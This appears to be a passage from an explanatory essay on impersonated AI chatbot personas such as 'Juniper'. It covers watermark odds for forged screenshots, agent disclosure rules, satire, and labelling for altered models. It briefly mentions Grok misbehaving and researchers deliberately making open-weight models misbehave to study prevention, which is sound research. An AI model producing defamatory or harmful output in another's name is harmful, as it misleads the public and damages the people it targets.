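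Suppose that half of all suspicious screenshots are forgeries, and that no forgery has a mark. If 90% of genuine answers keep their marks, the chance that an unmarked one is forged is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%. If only 10% keep them, the chance is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 53%, barely above the initial 50%. A company that cites a missing mark as proof of forgery should first show how often its marks survive a screenshot.

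Neither a mark nor the developer's signature identifies the outsider. Under the Commission's guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), developers should design AI agents, which carry out tasks for people, to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. This would help someone who receives a threatening email from an agent, if the agent's user hasn't tampered with the disclosure. It would be a bad rule for chatbots in general, because people ask them about illnesses and abusive employers and have good reason not to attach their names.

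### How much control should owners have?

The best argument for letting owners control their characters more tightly is that the public relies on the name. People who see "Juniper" above an answer may trust it because Juniper has been right before, and the person who borrowed the name did nothing to earn that trust. Ruiz would also be better off if fewer strangers could produce convincing accusations in Juniper's voice. Companies that profit from a character have the money to look for fakes, while Ruiz, who runs a dental practice, has little time to do so.

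But owners would probably use stronger powers against critics as well as liars. While Grok was misbehaving, Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, mocked it by posting a message that drifted into the same subject. The joke depended on sounding like Grok, and xAI should not have been able to stop it. European law still requires creators of obviously satirical or artistic deepfakes to disclose them, but lets them do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

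Researchers also need to make models misbehave to learn how to prevent it. Lu and colleagues could do this because the developers of the three models they used had released the parameters. If developers had to answer for everything anyone did with an altered copy, few companies would release their models. Many people who change models want something harmless, such as an assistant that speaks a neglected language.

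The law could instead focus on false claims about where words came from. Anyone could imitate Juniper's style, alter a copy or write a parody, but would be liable for passing the result off as the official Juniper. They would also still be liable for defaming Ruiz, whatever name they used. Owners would have no power over honest imitators under this rule, and careful forgers would still go uncaught.

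A labelling rule would help most with people who alter models openly. If they had to label each public version "based on Juniper, altered by [name]", naming someone a court could reach, Ruiz would have someone to write to, and Juniper's developer wouldn't have to approve the version first. A pseudonym would usually be enough, as long as the company hosting the model knew the person's real name and would give it to a judge who had seen good evidence of harm.
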